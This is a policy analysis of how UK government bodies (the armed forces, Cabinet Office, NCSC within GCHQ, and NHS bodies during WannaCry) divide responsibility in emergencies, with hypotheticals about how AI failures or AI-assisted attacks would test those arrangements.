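Even with the military in command, ministers could not use the armed forces however they liked. Johnson and the Home Secretary had been interested in "pushback", which means forcing boats to turn round. Royal Marines took part in trials off Weymouth, but the navy advised against it. The Channel's two shipping lanes have no gap between them, and deliberately colliding with an overloaded dinghy there would break the rules on saving life at sea. Ministers dropped the idea only after the two departments had disagreed in public, which the Forces News article says the committee found "deeply unedifying". In an AI emergency,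 a commander might similarly have to refuse to disable a group of servers because hospitals were also using them.

Isotrope still has a poor reputation in Parliament. In a 2025 exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Channel Crossings*, the committee's chair called it "a clear warning" and asked for any future military role in the Channel to be strictly limited. The complaint is partly that the government gave the military command of one stage of the problem and let people think the military was in charge of all of it. The government could easily make the same mistake with AI. A general could take charge of restoring bank payments and find that only the model's developer, in California, could correct the fault.

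### The Home Defence Programme

The Home Defence Programme is the government's effort to coordinate military and civilian plans for an international conflict that affects Britain. The Cabinet Office set it up in August 2024, according to Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) in *Government Departments*. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review later gave it more to do. Ministers accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations in the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025).

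Several of those recommendations concern home defence. According to a House of Lords Library summary, one is to make sure that the programme's plans meet the military's needs if a crisis turns into a war, with access to privately owned infrastructure and new laws where necessary. The reviewers also suggested a "new deal" between Defence and the operators of critical infrastructure, and a locally recruited reserve force, led by the army, to take on home defence tasks.

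Civilians run the programme. Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies and National Security*, named the COBR Director as its leader, with oversight from a deputy national security adviser and the Security Minister. In the same month, University of Exeter academics Tammer, Pitts and Stansfield complained in *Making Sense of Home Defence* that home defence had no senior owner in government and no agreed definition. If Jarvis was right, the programme did have a senior owner, but the academics mainly wanted a lead department with its own money, experienced staff and the authority to give other departments tasks. Jarvis's answer does not show that the COBR Director has all of these.

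Part of the work is to rewrite the War Books, the classified plans for how departments should respond to direct threats to the country. The government last updated them in 2004, according to Defence Online (2026). The original War Book, written before the First World War, set out what each department would do, and in what order, as the country went from peace to war. Allison (2026) recounts in *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* that it covered such things as requisitioning ships and imposing censorship. Ministers promised to finish the new versions by the end of 2026.

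The government intends to test its home defence plans in 2027 in Exercise Albiston Shadow. Langford (2026), in *Britain’s biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*, reports that it will be the largest home defence exercise in decades and will test the response to "hybrid" attacks, which mix methods such as sabotage and hacking and usually fall short of open war. The Cabinet Office is leading the exercise, and the Ministry of Defence is helping to design it.

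On 2 December 2026 the Standing Joint Command became the Homeland Joint Command, with a new operations centre in Aldershot and more than 19,000 military and civilian personnel. It is responsible for the armed forces' part in dealing with floods, wildfires, terrorism and cyberattacks, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new military command centre to boost homeland defence* (2026). The change does not give it authority over civilian responders.

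The ministry also claims that the new command brings all of its homeland defence capabilities "under one roof". But generals told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in May that the plan was to put air and missile defence under another headquarters, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Civilian help for the military

Military aid is normally given when a civil authority needs help. The Strategic Defence Review also recommended that the government codify the help civilian organisations would give the military. This would presumably mean settling in advance what the military could ask of them in a conflict, who could approve the request and who would pay. For example, a hospital might have to clear beds for wounded soldiers, or a haulage firm might have to lend its drivers.

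Progress has been slow, at least in public. In December 2025 Al Carns, a Defence minister, said that the Cabinet Office was leading the work and that departments were still establishing what support the armed forces would need (Carns, *National Security*, 2025). In April 2026 Jarvis still described the government's plans as in development (Jarvis, *Emergencies*, 2026).

New powers would come in a Defence Readiness Bill. Damian Johnson, the ministry's director of homeland security, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that officials were considering powers to mobilise industry and reserves and to secure access to infrastructure. The Bill was not in the King's Speech in May 2026, and Allison reported that by September ministers would promise only to introduce it within the current Parliament. General Collins told the peers that the delay would not stop the military getting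 ready, but General Griffiths, who commands the forces at home, said that they needed legislation to do things they "used to be able to do".

Griffiths's own plan, called Fortitude, gives a better idea of what the military might want. It has four parts:

- **Reliance** connects the military with councils, police and other local responders.
- **Sentinel** protects military sites and the infrastructure they depend on.
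- **Genesis** enlarges the workforce in a crisis by recalling former service personnel and perhaps recruiting civilian volunteers.
- **Forge** moves British, American and Canadian forces through the country and on to the continent, with police support.

Two of these could compete with the response to an AI emergency. Genesis, like calling up cyber reservists, may take people whose employers need them, although Johnson said the ministry would not necessarily take reservists away from important jobs in industry. Forge would need roads, railways and ports, and people to run them, when civilians might be short of all four.

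### When a failure turns out to be an attack

Suppose several large ports use the same AI system to decide which containers to unload and which lorries to let in, and one Monday it starts turning lorries away. The Department for Transport leads the response, and by Tuesday military planners are helping it get food and medicine out by hand. This is much like Operation Rescript, and there is no reason for the military to take charge.

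On Wednesday the National Cyber Security Centre finds that a hostile state has tampered with the system. Under the existing rules, the Home Office would then share the lead with the Department for Transport. A hostile state's involvement does not by itself put the military in command. The Defence Committee noted that the armed forces were one part of a response by several agencies after Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

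But ministers would be under pressure to show that they were treating the incident as an attack, and Isotrope is a precedent for giving the military command in peacetime. They would probably regret doing so here, because the ports would still have the same faulty software and a brigadier would know less than the harbour masters about running a port without it.

It is also harder to tell a failure from an attack in software than at sea. Heappey told the Defence Committee that the navy's command centre at Northwood would deal with a Russian warship, while the civilian agencies' joint centre would still deal with ordinary smuggling or illegal fishing. He added that an everyday problem could escalate beyond what the joint centre's ships could handle. A warship is fairly easy to recognise, but when AI-assisted attackers hit the pensions department in November 2026, the Prime Minister took four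 days to confirm that they had used AI.

If the lead department changed whenever the evidence did, staff at the ports could have to answer to the transport department, then the Home Office, then the Ministry of Defence, all within a week. It would be better for the transport department to keep running the ports throughout and for someone else to pursue the attackers.

If NATO were moving troops to eastern Europe that same week, the military would need the same ports. The soldiers the department has been asking for to direct lorries would be busy loading their own vehicles, and the Homeland Joint Command would want the department to find it drivers and space on the quayside. COBR should decide whether ammunition or insulin goes through the gate first, since neither the port's managers nor the general can weigh one against the other.

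In the autumn of 2020, Ministry of Defence staff planned for a winter in which the pandemic, floods, disruption from Brexit and a terrorist attack all made demands on the forces at once. Stickland described this as trying to create "the most difficult day". Those events were largely independent, so they would all have coincided only by bad luck. But a hostile state can choose its timing, and it has good reason to disrupt the ports in the week when the army needs them. The help that civilians received in 2020 is least likely to be available then.

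Ministers have not said publicly how much help the military could still give at home if the army were mobilised for war. When an MP asked in October 2025 how effective the army's support for domestic resilience would then be, Carns (2025), in *Army*, did not give an assessment but replied that all three services would continue to contribute and that some personnel were already at very high readiness.

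Griffiths told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the forces would run exercises at home and overseas in parallel during 2027, partly to see how the two sets of demands conflict. Albiston Shadow could put the same problem to ministers, for example by having the transport department request 500 soldiers for the ports on the same morning that the Homeland Joint Command asks the department for 500 lorry drivers.

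## The decision to put the NCSC inside GCHQ

The National Cyber Security Centre started work in October 2016, after a long discussion in government about who should own it. Ministers rejected a plan to bring the existing cyber teams together under a coordinator and made the whole centre part of GCHQ.

Robert Hannigan's *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019) gives a first-hand account of the decision. Hannigan was then director of GCHQ, which gained staff and responsibilities as a result. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published the paper as a personal perspective. William Hague, who had chaired the Cabinet committee on cyber security, praises the decision in the foreword. Both men are good sources on what ministers and officials were thinking, but they are not neutral about whether the decision was right.

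### Too many bodies and too few experts

In 2007 Gordon Brown, then Prime Minister, ordered the first attempt to define the government's role in cyber security. Hannigan counts some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies that thought they had a key part in it. Between them they advised government, businesses and private citizens, but very few of the advisers had deep technical skills. When larger attacks began, it was unclear which body would handle any particular one.

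Only two parts of government recruited and kept real experts. MI5, the domestic security service, had a small group that advised the operators of critical infrastructure. The main centre of expertise was the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the arm of GCHQ that protected government information. CESG advised departments on encryption and other safeguards, but had little power to make them follow its advice. Many GCHQ staff also saw a posting to CESG as a step down from gathering intelligence.

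Ministers kept adding organisations, and by 2014 there was a cyber policy office in the Cabinet Office, an operations centre and a threat assessment centre at GCHQ, a scheme for sharing information with industry, and a national Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UK. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, visited GCHQ's London office to tell Hannigan that industry was getting advice from too many places, and he told George Osborne, the Chancellor, the same thing.

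Surveys also suggested that the government's general approach, encouraging companies and individuals to protect themselves, had worked for a while before the gains levelled off. Ministers wanted the state to do more to protect them directly, for instance by working with telecommunications companies to make networks across the country harder to attack. That would need technical staff, and most of them were at GCHQ.

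### Why ministers chose GCHQ

Under the coordinator plan, which resembled the Australian system of the time, the teams would have worked in one place but still answered to their own departments. Many departments liked this because they would have kept control. Hannigan objects that the plan fell well short of what ministers wanted. In an emergency, a coordinator could have called the teams to a meeting but could not have ordered any of them to drop other work and help a hospital.

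Ministers thought GCHQ was the obvious owner because of its skills. David Cameron, then Prime Minister, told Hannigan that many departments got involved after a cyber incident but that most of the questions ended up with GCHQ. This argument is a little circular, because GCHQ had the best people partly because earlier ministers had paid for them. The coalition government had launched a £650 million cyber programme in 2010 and given GCHQ nearly 60% of the money. But by 2015 those people worked at GCHQ, and a new agency would have had to persuade them to leave.

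GCHQ also had secret data. It was detecting and defending against a growing number of serious attacks, although officials had assumed that open bodies such as CERT-UK could deal with most incidents and would call in GCHQ for the most sophisticated attacks by foreign states. If GCHQ's analysts have already seen an attacker's servers, colleagues in the same organisation can use that knowledge without negotiating for it. Jeremy Fleming, who succeeded Hannigan, said that the NCSC had drawn on GCHQ's data, analysis, skills and partnerships in its first year, when it handled more than 590 significant incidents (Out-Law, *National Cyber Security Centre complementing GCHQ efforts to address UK's cyber risk*).

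More recent figures give this argument some support. In the year to May 2026 the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and it believed about 75% of them were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC may be more likely to take on an incident if it suspects a state, so the share among all attacks could be lower. Its chief executive said in April 2026 that criminal threats such as ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, were still the most common risk to organisations (Daily Maverick, 2026). A company attacked by an ordinary criminal gang may need engineering help more than intelligence from intercepted messages.

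The other reason was that foreign intelligence agencies would share information with GCHQ. Hannigan writes that GCHQ's full ownership of the NCSC reassured them about security, and that they could not easily have dealt with a new civil service body. He was well placed to know, but this is the hardest of his reasons for an outsider to check.

All three reasons apply better to some AI emergencies than to others. If a hostile state used AI agents to attack the power grid, GCHQ might know who was behind them, and the Americans might know more. If a faulty update made a bank's AI model block people's wages, intercepts and allies would be of little use. GCHQ's engineers might still help, but the people who built the model could probably help more.

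### Resistance from both sides

Other departments worried about handing control to a secret agency with an unusual culture. Hannigan says Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, played the decisive part by giving up his own cyber staff to the new centre. Hannigan thinks resistance inside GCHQ was probably the greater difficulty. Even CESG was unsure whether it wanted to move from advising government departments to taking responsibility for the whole country.

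Osborne announced the plan in November 2015. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC celebrates eight years as Horne blows in*, the government at first described the centre as a "cyber force" within GCHQ that would stand ready for major incidents. The centre took over CESG's national role, CERT-UK, the threat assessment centre and the MI5 team. By early 2019 it had about 740 staff. Its headquarters went into a new commercial building in Victoria, near Whitehall. Most of the work there would be unclassified, and people without security clearance could come in. Several hundred staff stayed at GCHQ's secure buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere.

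The American reporter Ken Dilanian visited the NCSC around its second anniversary in 2018. His article, *A British invention that U.S. spies should copy*, cites Chris Inglis, a former deputy head of the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, as an admirer of the centre. The article contrasts the NCSC with what happened in 2015 when the FBI noticed that Russian hackers had got into the Democratic National Committee. An agent phoned and reached a help-desk contractor, who wasn't sure the call was genuine and did nothing. Party officials took another eight months to accept that they had a problem.

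That is a good argument for having one body whose job is to make sure the victim understands, but a weaker one for putting that body in an intelligence agency, because a civilian agency could also have kept phoning until it reached somebody senior.

### Who answers to whom

The chief executive of the NCSC sits on GCHQ's board and reports to its director, who reports to the Foreign Secretary. But when Hannigan was writing, a Cabinet Office minister, David Lidington, had lead responsibility for the national cyber strategy and for reporting to Parliament on the NCSC's performance.

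The chain of command is the same, but different people now hold the posts. Richard Horne is chief executive of the NCSC and launched its annual review in November 2026 (*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*). Anne Keast-Butler is director of GCHQ (Alexander Martin, *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*, 2026). Ed Miliband became Foreign Secretary on 20 July 2026, and Louise Haigh took over the Cabinet Office the same day (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Miliband's most senior official, Lindy Cameron, who appeared beside him at the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in November, ran the NCSC before Horne.

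Responsibility for cyber policy has moved much more. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirms that the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, so the technology secretary is no longer its minister, although the institute's website implies otherwise. Telecommunications went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and so did cyber security policy, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*.

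| Responsibility | Early 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the NCSC | Director of GCHQ, under the Foreign Secretary | Director of GCHQ, under the Foreign Secretary |
| National cyber strategy | Cabinet Office minister | Security Minister, who is due to present its successor |
| Cyber security policy across government | Cabinet Office | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI strategy and testing of advanced models | No AI Security Institute yet | Cabinet Office |

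The strategy's successor is the National Cyber Action Plan. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the Security Minister would set it out (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Angela Eagle became Security Minister in June 2026, working jointly in the Home Office and the Cabinet Office (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial appointments: 12 June 2026*). The list of senior appointments that followed the change of prime minister in July does not include the post. The government had meant to publish the plan by the end of 2025, but after several delays officials were aiming for 9 December 2026 (Alexander Martin, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, 2026).

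### What the NCSC leaves to the police and regulators

The NCSC gives advice, assesses threats, shares information with companies and leads the response to major incidents. It also directly helps defend government networks and some critical infrastructure. Its founders kept several other jobs out of it.

The police stayed outside the NCSC because British police forces and prosecutors are independent, and putting them under an intelligence official's command would have been improper. But almost every cyberattack is also a crime, so the NCSC needs to work with them. The National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, works closely with the centre but does not take orders from it. Hannigan says this arrangement works well, and credits the people who led the police bodies at the time.

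A company under attack could still face conflicting requests. Detectives may want it to preserve a hacked server as evidence, while the NCSC may want it to wipe the server and restore the service. Neither can overrule the other, so the two would have to agree.

Hannigan and his colleagues also resisted suggestions that the NCSC should become a regulator. They thought that bodies that knew a particular industry would regulate it better, and that companies would tell the NCSC less if it could punish them. The centre advises regulators instead. For example, it can help the Information Commissioner's Office judge whether a company took reasonable steps to protect personal data, but the commissioner decides on any fine.

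The drawback is that the NCSC can only work with a private company by consent. It can't order the company to report an attack, let NCSC specialists in or disconnect a machine, and it can't punish the company for ignoring its advice. Suppose NCSC analysts conclude that a delivery firm's AI agent is spreading malicious software to its customers. They can phone the firm and advise it to switch the agent off. If the directors refuse because it is the week before Christmas, the analysts have to find somebody else with the power to force them.

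Hannigan thinks Britain has been too slow to regulate and has relied too much on urging organisations to act, but he objects to the NCSC doing the regulating. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, would strengthen the rules for essential services, but Martin reports that nobody expects the new law to be enforced before 2028. Narayan said ministers were also considering how to get organisations to report near misses involving AI.

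### The six categories of incident

The NCSC sorts attacks into six categories by how much harm they do. Hannigan describes them as follows:

| Category | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| C1 | A national emergency, with sustained disruption of essential services that leads to loss of life or severe economic or social consequences |
| C2 | A serious impact on a large part of the population, the economy or government |
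| C3 | A serious impact on a large organisation or on wider government |
| C4 | A possible threat to a medium-sized organisation |
| C5 | A threat to a small organisation, among other things |
| C6 | An attack on an individual, to which the police lead the response |

By early 2019 the NCSC had not faced a C1 attack, although the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 had come close.

Sorting attacks by their effects makes sense, because a sophisticated attack on one dental practice matters less than a simple one that stops ambulances. But somebody has to choose a category before knowing the effects. If intruders are in an electricity company's control network but there have been no power cuts, the attack might look like C3 on Saturday morning and C1 by the evening.

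AI could also carry out many small attacks whose combined scale is easy to miss. If AI agents broke into 5,000 small firms in one night, each break-in would look like a C5 incident, and many firms would probably call their own IT contractor. Together the attacks might be rated C2, but only once someone noticed they were connected. A body that collects reports from across the country is more likely to notice this than individual contractors are, provided enough firms report.

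The categories are for attacks, so an AI system that fails without being attacked does not clearly fit any of them, even if it does as much damage as a C1 attack. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that the government was working with the NCSC, the digital department and the AI Security Institute on plans for AI agents that cause serious harm. He described this as "the first steps".

### Divided ministerial responsibility

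Critics of the arrangement can fairly ask which minister is responsible when the NCSC gets something wrong. Hannigan, who helped to design the system, concedes that accountability to Parliament is "still a work in progress".

The problem could be practical as well as constitutional. Suppose attackers hit the banks and the hospitals on the same morning, and the NCSC has enough specialists to help only one properly. The Treasury and the health department would both want the specialists. The decision would start with Horne and could go up to Keast-Butler and then Miliband, none of whom is answerable for banks or hospitals.

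One reply is that cyber security affects every department, so most of them would be outside the chain of command wherever the NCSC sat. Moving it to the Treasury might please the banks but would not help the hospitals, and COBR could resolve the dispute in any case. This reply seems right about the choice of owner, but it does not settle who should answer for cyber policy between emergencies.

Hannigan doubts that a dedicated cyber minister would help, because such ministers tend to be junior and have little influence even over their own departments. Coordination worked better under Hague and then Osborne, who were senior and close to Cameron, but a later prime minister might have nobody like them to appoint.

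The reorganisation of July 2026 revived the worry. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Media UK whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated in different parts of government, given how closely the NCSC and the AI Security Institute need to work together. Jake Taylor of Filigran, another software company, saw some logic in putting cyber security beside telecommunications and digital services. Both work for companies that sell technology, and their comments were predictions, made within weeks of the change.

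### Scrutiny behind closed doors

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, examines the secret part of the NCSC's work and takes most of its evidence in private. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked the government how it evaluates whether the NCSC is effective. Uma Kumaran, answering for the Foreign Office in *National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), listed GCHQ's internal processes, the Intelligence and Security Committee and the government's wider audit arrangements. She gave no results from any of them and did not mention a published independent evaluation.

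Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, answered questions about funding and staff from another parliamentary committee in 2018. Hannigan notes that an exact breakdown remained unclear, partly because some of the money came from the intelligence agencies' shared budget.

In defence of the system, a committee that can see secret material may ask better questions than one that can't. If the NCSC had known about a weakness in a hospital AI system for a month before attackers used it, the Intelligence and Security Committee would be more likely than the Health Committee to find out. But the patients and hospital managers might never learn what it found. Ordinary committees can still judge the government's wider performance. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign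 cyberattacks, as Martin reports.

### A culture of secrecy

GCHQ was once so secret that Britain expelled an American journalist for naming it in a story, Dilanian recalls. Fleming admitted in 2017 that the rest of the agency could find it "deeply challenging" that the NCSC talked to the press, visited schools and worked without security classifications. Given that history, GCHQ might hold back a warning that the public needs.

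The NCSC has partly answered this. It brings in people from companies to work beside its officials, and its experts explain their advice in public blogs, though mostly without giving their names. Ciaran Martin said in 2018 that the NCSC got advice out "literally within the hour" after major incidents. Its present chief executive, Richard Horne, came from the accountancy firm PwC rather than an intelligence agency, and had earlier worked on cyber security at Barclays, according to The Independent's *National Cyber Security Centre names Richard Horne as new chief executive*.

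In 2019 Hannigan, who by then worked in the private sector, thought the NCSC still had to convince companies that the government would share information as well as receive it, and quickly enough to be useful. This criticism carries more weight than his praise, because he had good reason to defend the centre.

Taking the NCSC out of GCHQ would not remove the conflict between issuing warnings and protecting intelligence sources. If GCHQ learned from an intercepted message that attackers were about to use a flaw in an AI system that schedules hospital operations, someone would still have to decide how much to tell hospitals without revealing the source. At present, GCHQ's director is responsible for both the source and the warning, and can decide quickly. A separate agency might push harder for publication, but only if it knew about the message.

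### Whether companies trust an intelligence agency

Companies might hesitate to report an attack to an agency that also spies. This was a concern in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked details of surveillance by GCHQ and its allies. Hannigan answers that industry was "universally in favour" of a centre with deep expertise. A whole country's businesses are unlikely to agree unanimously on any proposal, and those who spoke to him as director of GCHQ may not have been typical.

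The best-known independent figure comes from the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2018, which Dilanian cites. Only 3% of businesses recalled relying on government information, advice or guidance. Some of the rest may have distrusted GCHQ, but others had probably never heard of the NCSC or were happy with their IT supplier, so the figure does not settle the matter. A senior official told Dilanian that executives who got a call from the centre sometimes doubted that it was a real government agency, which suggests that obscurity was a bigger problem than distrust, at least then. By 2026 the NCSC's website had a guide to spotting scammers who pretend to be from the NCSC, so criminals seem to expect people to recognise the name.

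More than 4,000 companies and other organisations had joined the information-sharing scheme by 2019, which shows that many were willing to deal with GCHQ in some way. But it is much easier for a company to receive warnings about other people's problems than to admit that it has lost its customers' data. The number of incidents the NCSC handles is also weak evidence of companies' willingness to report attacks, because it leaves out those that kept quiet. A better test would be to ask companies that had suffered serious attacks whom they told, and why.

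Companies are probably more willing to ask the NCSC for help because it is not a regulator. A finance director who is afraid of a fine can call it without calling the body that would impose one. Fear of regulators, customers and newspapers may deter many British companies more than fear of spies.

An AI developer might have more reason to be wary. GCHQ also helps to run the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations every day, according to officials quoted by Alexander Martin (2026) in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force*. People also move between defence and attack. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's founding director of operations, had worked on both before he joined, and in December 2026 he returned to GCHQ in an agency-wide role. His experience of attack must have made him better at defence. But a company in California deciding whether to show the NCSC exactly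 how its model's safeguards had failed could reasonably ask who else at GCHQ would see the details, especially as the agency sometimes keeps software flaws secret for its own use.

The leading developers already let the AI Security Institute test some models before release, and the institute, unlike the NCSC, is not part of an intelligence agency. In an emergency, developers might give it details that they would hesitate to give the NCSC. The institute would then need their permission to pass those details on, or a clear rule allowing it to do so without asking.

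## WannaCry and the health service, 2017

The NCSC was seven months old when it faced its first large test. On Friday 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and displaying demands for payment in Bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. In Britain it did most of its damage in the National Health Service, although the attack was not aimed specifically at hospitals.

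Two official accounts cover the response in England. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published its *Investigation* in 2017. Smart (2018) wrote the *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* as chief information officer for health and social care, so he was partly judging his own colleagues.

### How the worm spread

WannaCry was a worm that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone opening an email or clicking on a link. It used a flaw in the file-sharing software in Microsoft Windows. Each infected machine tried to connect to others at random internet addresses and could infect any with the same flaw. The worm also spread through N3, the broadband network that connected NHS sites in England.

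The technique came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the agency's tools in April 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *How global WannaCry ransomware attacks were culled by this accidental hero*. The leak was awkward for any intelligence agency that also gives security advice, including GCHQ, which has rules for deciding when to keep a flaw secret.

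Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, before the leak and two months before the attack. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent out alerts in March and April asking organisations to install it. Smart found that none of the 80 affected trusts had done so. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services.)

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Over half of local NHS organisations told Smart's review that they had put off patching because they worried about taking clinical systems out of service. Only about 5% of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and hospitals had to wait for the manufacturer to update them.

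Trusts could still have protected themselves by isolating those machines or managing their firewalls properly. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not require them to fix the problems.

### The web address that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped the worm by accident during a week off. He described this in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). At about 2:30pm he found the British platform for sharing information on cyber threats full of reports from the NHS. He got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher, ran it on a test machine and saw it trying to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address so that infected machines would connect to his server and he could track them, as he had done with several thousand other addresses in the previous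 year.

Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to connect to that address, and it shut itself down if the connection succeeded. Hutchins had made the connection succeed by registering the address.

He thinks the worm's makers wanted it to detect test machines, which often answer every web request, so that researchers couldn't study it. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also gives the theory that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of control.

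At first Hutchins didn't know that registering the address had stopped the worm. Early that evening an employee told him it had caused the worm to lock everyone's files, but another researcher then reported the opposite on Twitter. Hutchins ran the worm again with the address working and then with it blocked, and confirmed that he had stopped it.

WannaCry resembled an AI accident in that nobody was steering the worm, and responders had to act before they knew who had made it or what it was for. The person who took the decisive step was doing something routine and didn't know what effect it would have. For a few minutes he thought he had made things worse. People trying to stop a runaway AI agent might have to take the same kind of risk, for example by cutting off a server without knowing whether the agent would halt or move elsewhere.

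But WannaCry was much more predictable than an AI agent would be. Once Hutchins had tested his copy, he could be fairly sure how identical copies would behave. Even so, he warned that someone could remove the check and release the worm again.

### What happened to patients

The National Audit Office gives these figures for England:

| Effect | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts with infected, locked devices | 34 of 236, including 25 that ran acute hospitals |
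| Trusts with disruption but no reported infection | 46 |
| Infected GP practices | 595 |
| Appointments known to have been lost | 6,912 |
| Estimated total of lost appointments and operations | About 19,500 |
| Lost urgent appointments for suspected cancer | At least 139 |
| Hospitals that sent some emergency patients elsewhere | 5 |

NHS England, which ran the national response, estimated the total number of lost appointments from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments and didn't plan to count them. It had no figures for lost GP appointments or diverted ambulances. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but the records were so incomplete that some harm could have gone unnoticed. The health department later put the cost at about £92 million, most of it for IT work, according to the technology site DIGIT. In Scotland, the attack affected about 1% of NHS computers, according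 to the Scottish Government's *Cyber security* (2017).

Some of the disruption came from attempts to avoid infection. Several trusts received no useful central guidance early on Friday and shut down email and other systems on their own initiative. Shutting down email cut them off from national advice and probably did little to protect them, since NHS Digital found no case of the worm spreading through the NHS email system. Their caution was understandable, because people at first assumed that the attack had arrived by email.

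The government's early figures were too low. On Saturday the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, said the attack had hit 48 trusts and all but six were working normally, according to Gulf Times' *UK health system has recovered from cyber attack*. She was presumably relying on what trusts had reported by then. NHS England eventually counted at least 80 affected trusts, and hospitals kept cancelling appointments for most of the following week.

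### Who led the response

The health department had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but it had never tested the plan locally. The National Audit Office found that, because the NHS had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. The department led on cyber matters, while NHS England dealt with major incidents such as train crashes. Hospital staff rang NHS England, NHS Digital or the local police.

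NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06pm on Friday. It declared a major incident at 4pm, but officials did not decide until 6:45pm that NHS England would lead. According to Hutchins, he had already registered the address by then.

| Body | What it did and when |
|---|---|
| NHS Digital | Alerted the health department just after 1pm on Friday and sent out technical advice at 4:55pm. During the response it sent 54 staff to help hospitals. |
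| NHS England | Declared a major incident at 4pm on Friday. It concentrated on emergency care over the weekend, then on GP practices and repairs, and ended the incident at 5:30pm the next Friday. |
| Health department | Briefed ministers, dealt with the NCSC and the police, and oversaw the NHS bodies throughout. |
| NCSC | Supported organisations across the country from Friday, published guidance by Saturday and warned on Monday that more cases might appear. |
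| National Crime Agency | Led the criminal investigation. By Monday its officers and the police were visiting NHS sites to help victims and secure evidence. |
| COBR | Met on Saturday with Rudd in the chair. It later collected reports from every council in England, none of which had found an infection. |

Ministers met in COBR because of a cyberattack for the first time, according to Technology Magazine's *National Cyber Security Centre report details cybersecurity threats and responses*. Rudd chaired the meeting even though the health department was the lead department, so the minister speaking for the government was not the one answerable for hospitals. Neither official account describes this as a problem, perhaps because the worm had stopped locking machines before COBR met.

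Communication was a more obvious problem. On Sunday NHS England and NHS Digital emailed all trusts advising them not to pay the ransom, but the message didn't always get through. NHS Improvement, which supervised trusts, telephoned their chief executives instead. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones, and both national bodies and trusts said it worked well. Smart found that NHS England and NHS Digital asked hospitals for information separately, so staff had to answer the same questions more than once while trying to repair their systems. Hospitals that wanted information or support tended to turn to NHS Improvement.

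The response also depended on NHS England's IT staff coming in voluntarily, because the team had no on-call arrangements. Smart pointed out that most major incidents are either intense and short, like a bombing, or long and slow, like a strike. A cyberattack can be intense for days, so the people managing it need others to take over from them.

### Whether anyone asked for military help

Neither the National Audit Office nor Smart mentions a request for military aid, or any discussion of one. This doesn't prove that nobody raised the idea, since neither set out to examine it. The auditors' table of responsibilities lists the Home Office and the National Crime Agency but not the armed forces.

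The NHS would have struggled to meet the Ministry of Defence's criteria for military aid, because it had other sources of help. Nearby hospitals took emergency patients under mutual aid. Civilian IT teams had rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected GP practices by the following Wednesday.

If the worm had still been spreading when GP surgeries reopened on Monday morning, the NHS might have run out of technicians, because many surgeries needed somebody to visit and install the patch by hand. Soldiers could perhaps have helped install it, probably under a Defence Council Order.

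### What the link with GCHQ contributed

Hutchins credits the NCSC's information-sharing scheme with helping to identify the malware. The centre also made sure that nobody mistook his server for a criminal one, and used his data to notify British victims. But the information-sharing scheme didn't depend on secret intelligence. Hannigan dates it to 2013, three years before the NCSC opened, and a private company later hosted it.

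The centre published practical guidance by Saturday, and the NCSC's *Latest statement on international ransomware cyber attack* (2017) gave separate steps on Monday for large organisations and for home users and small firms. The centre also sent experts to some of the victims, according to TechSpective (2017). A civilian agency with the same engineers could have done all this, but ministers had chosen GCHQ partly because it already had them.

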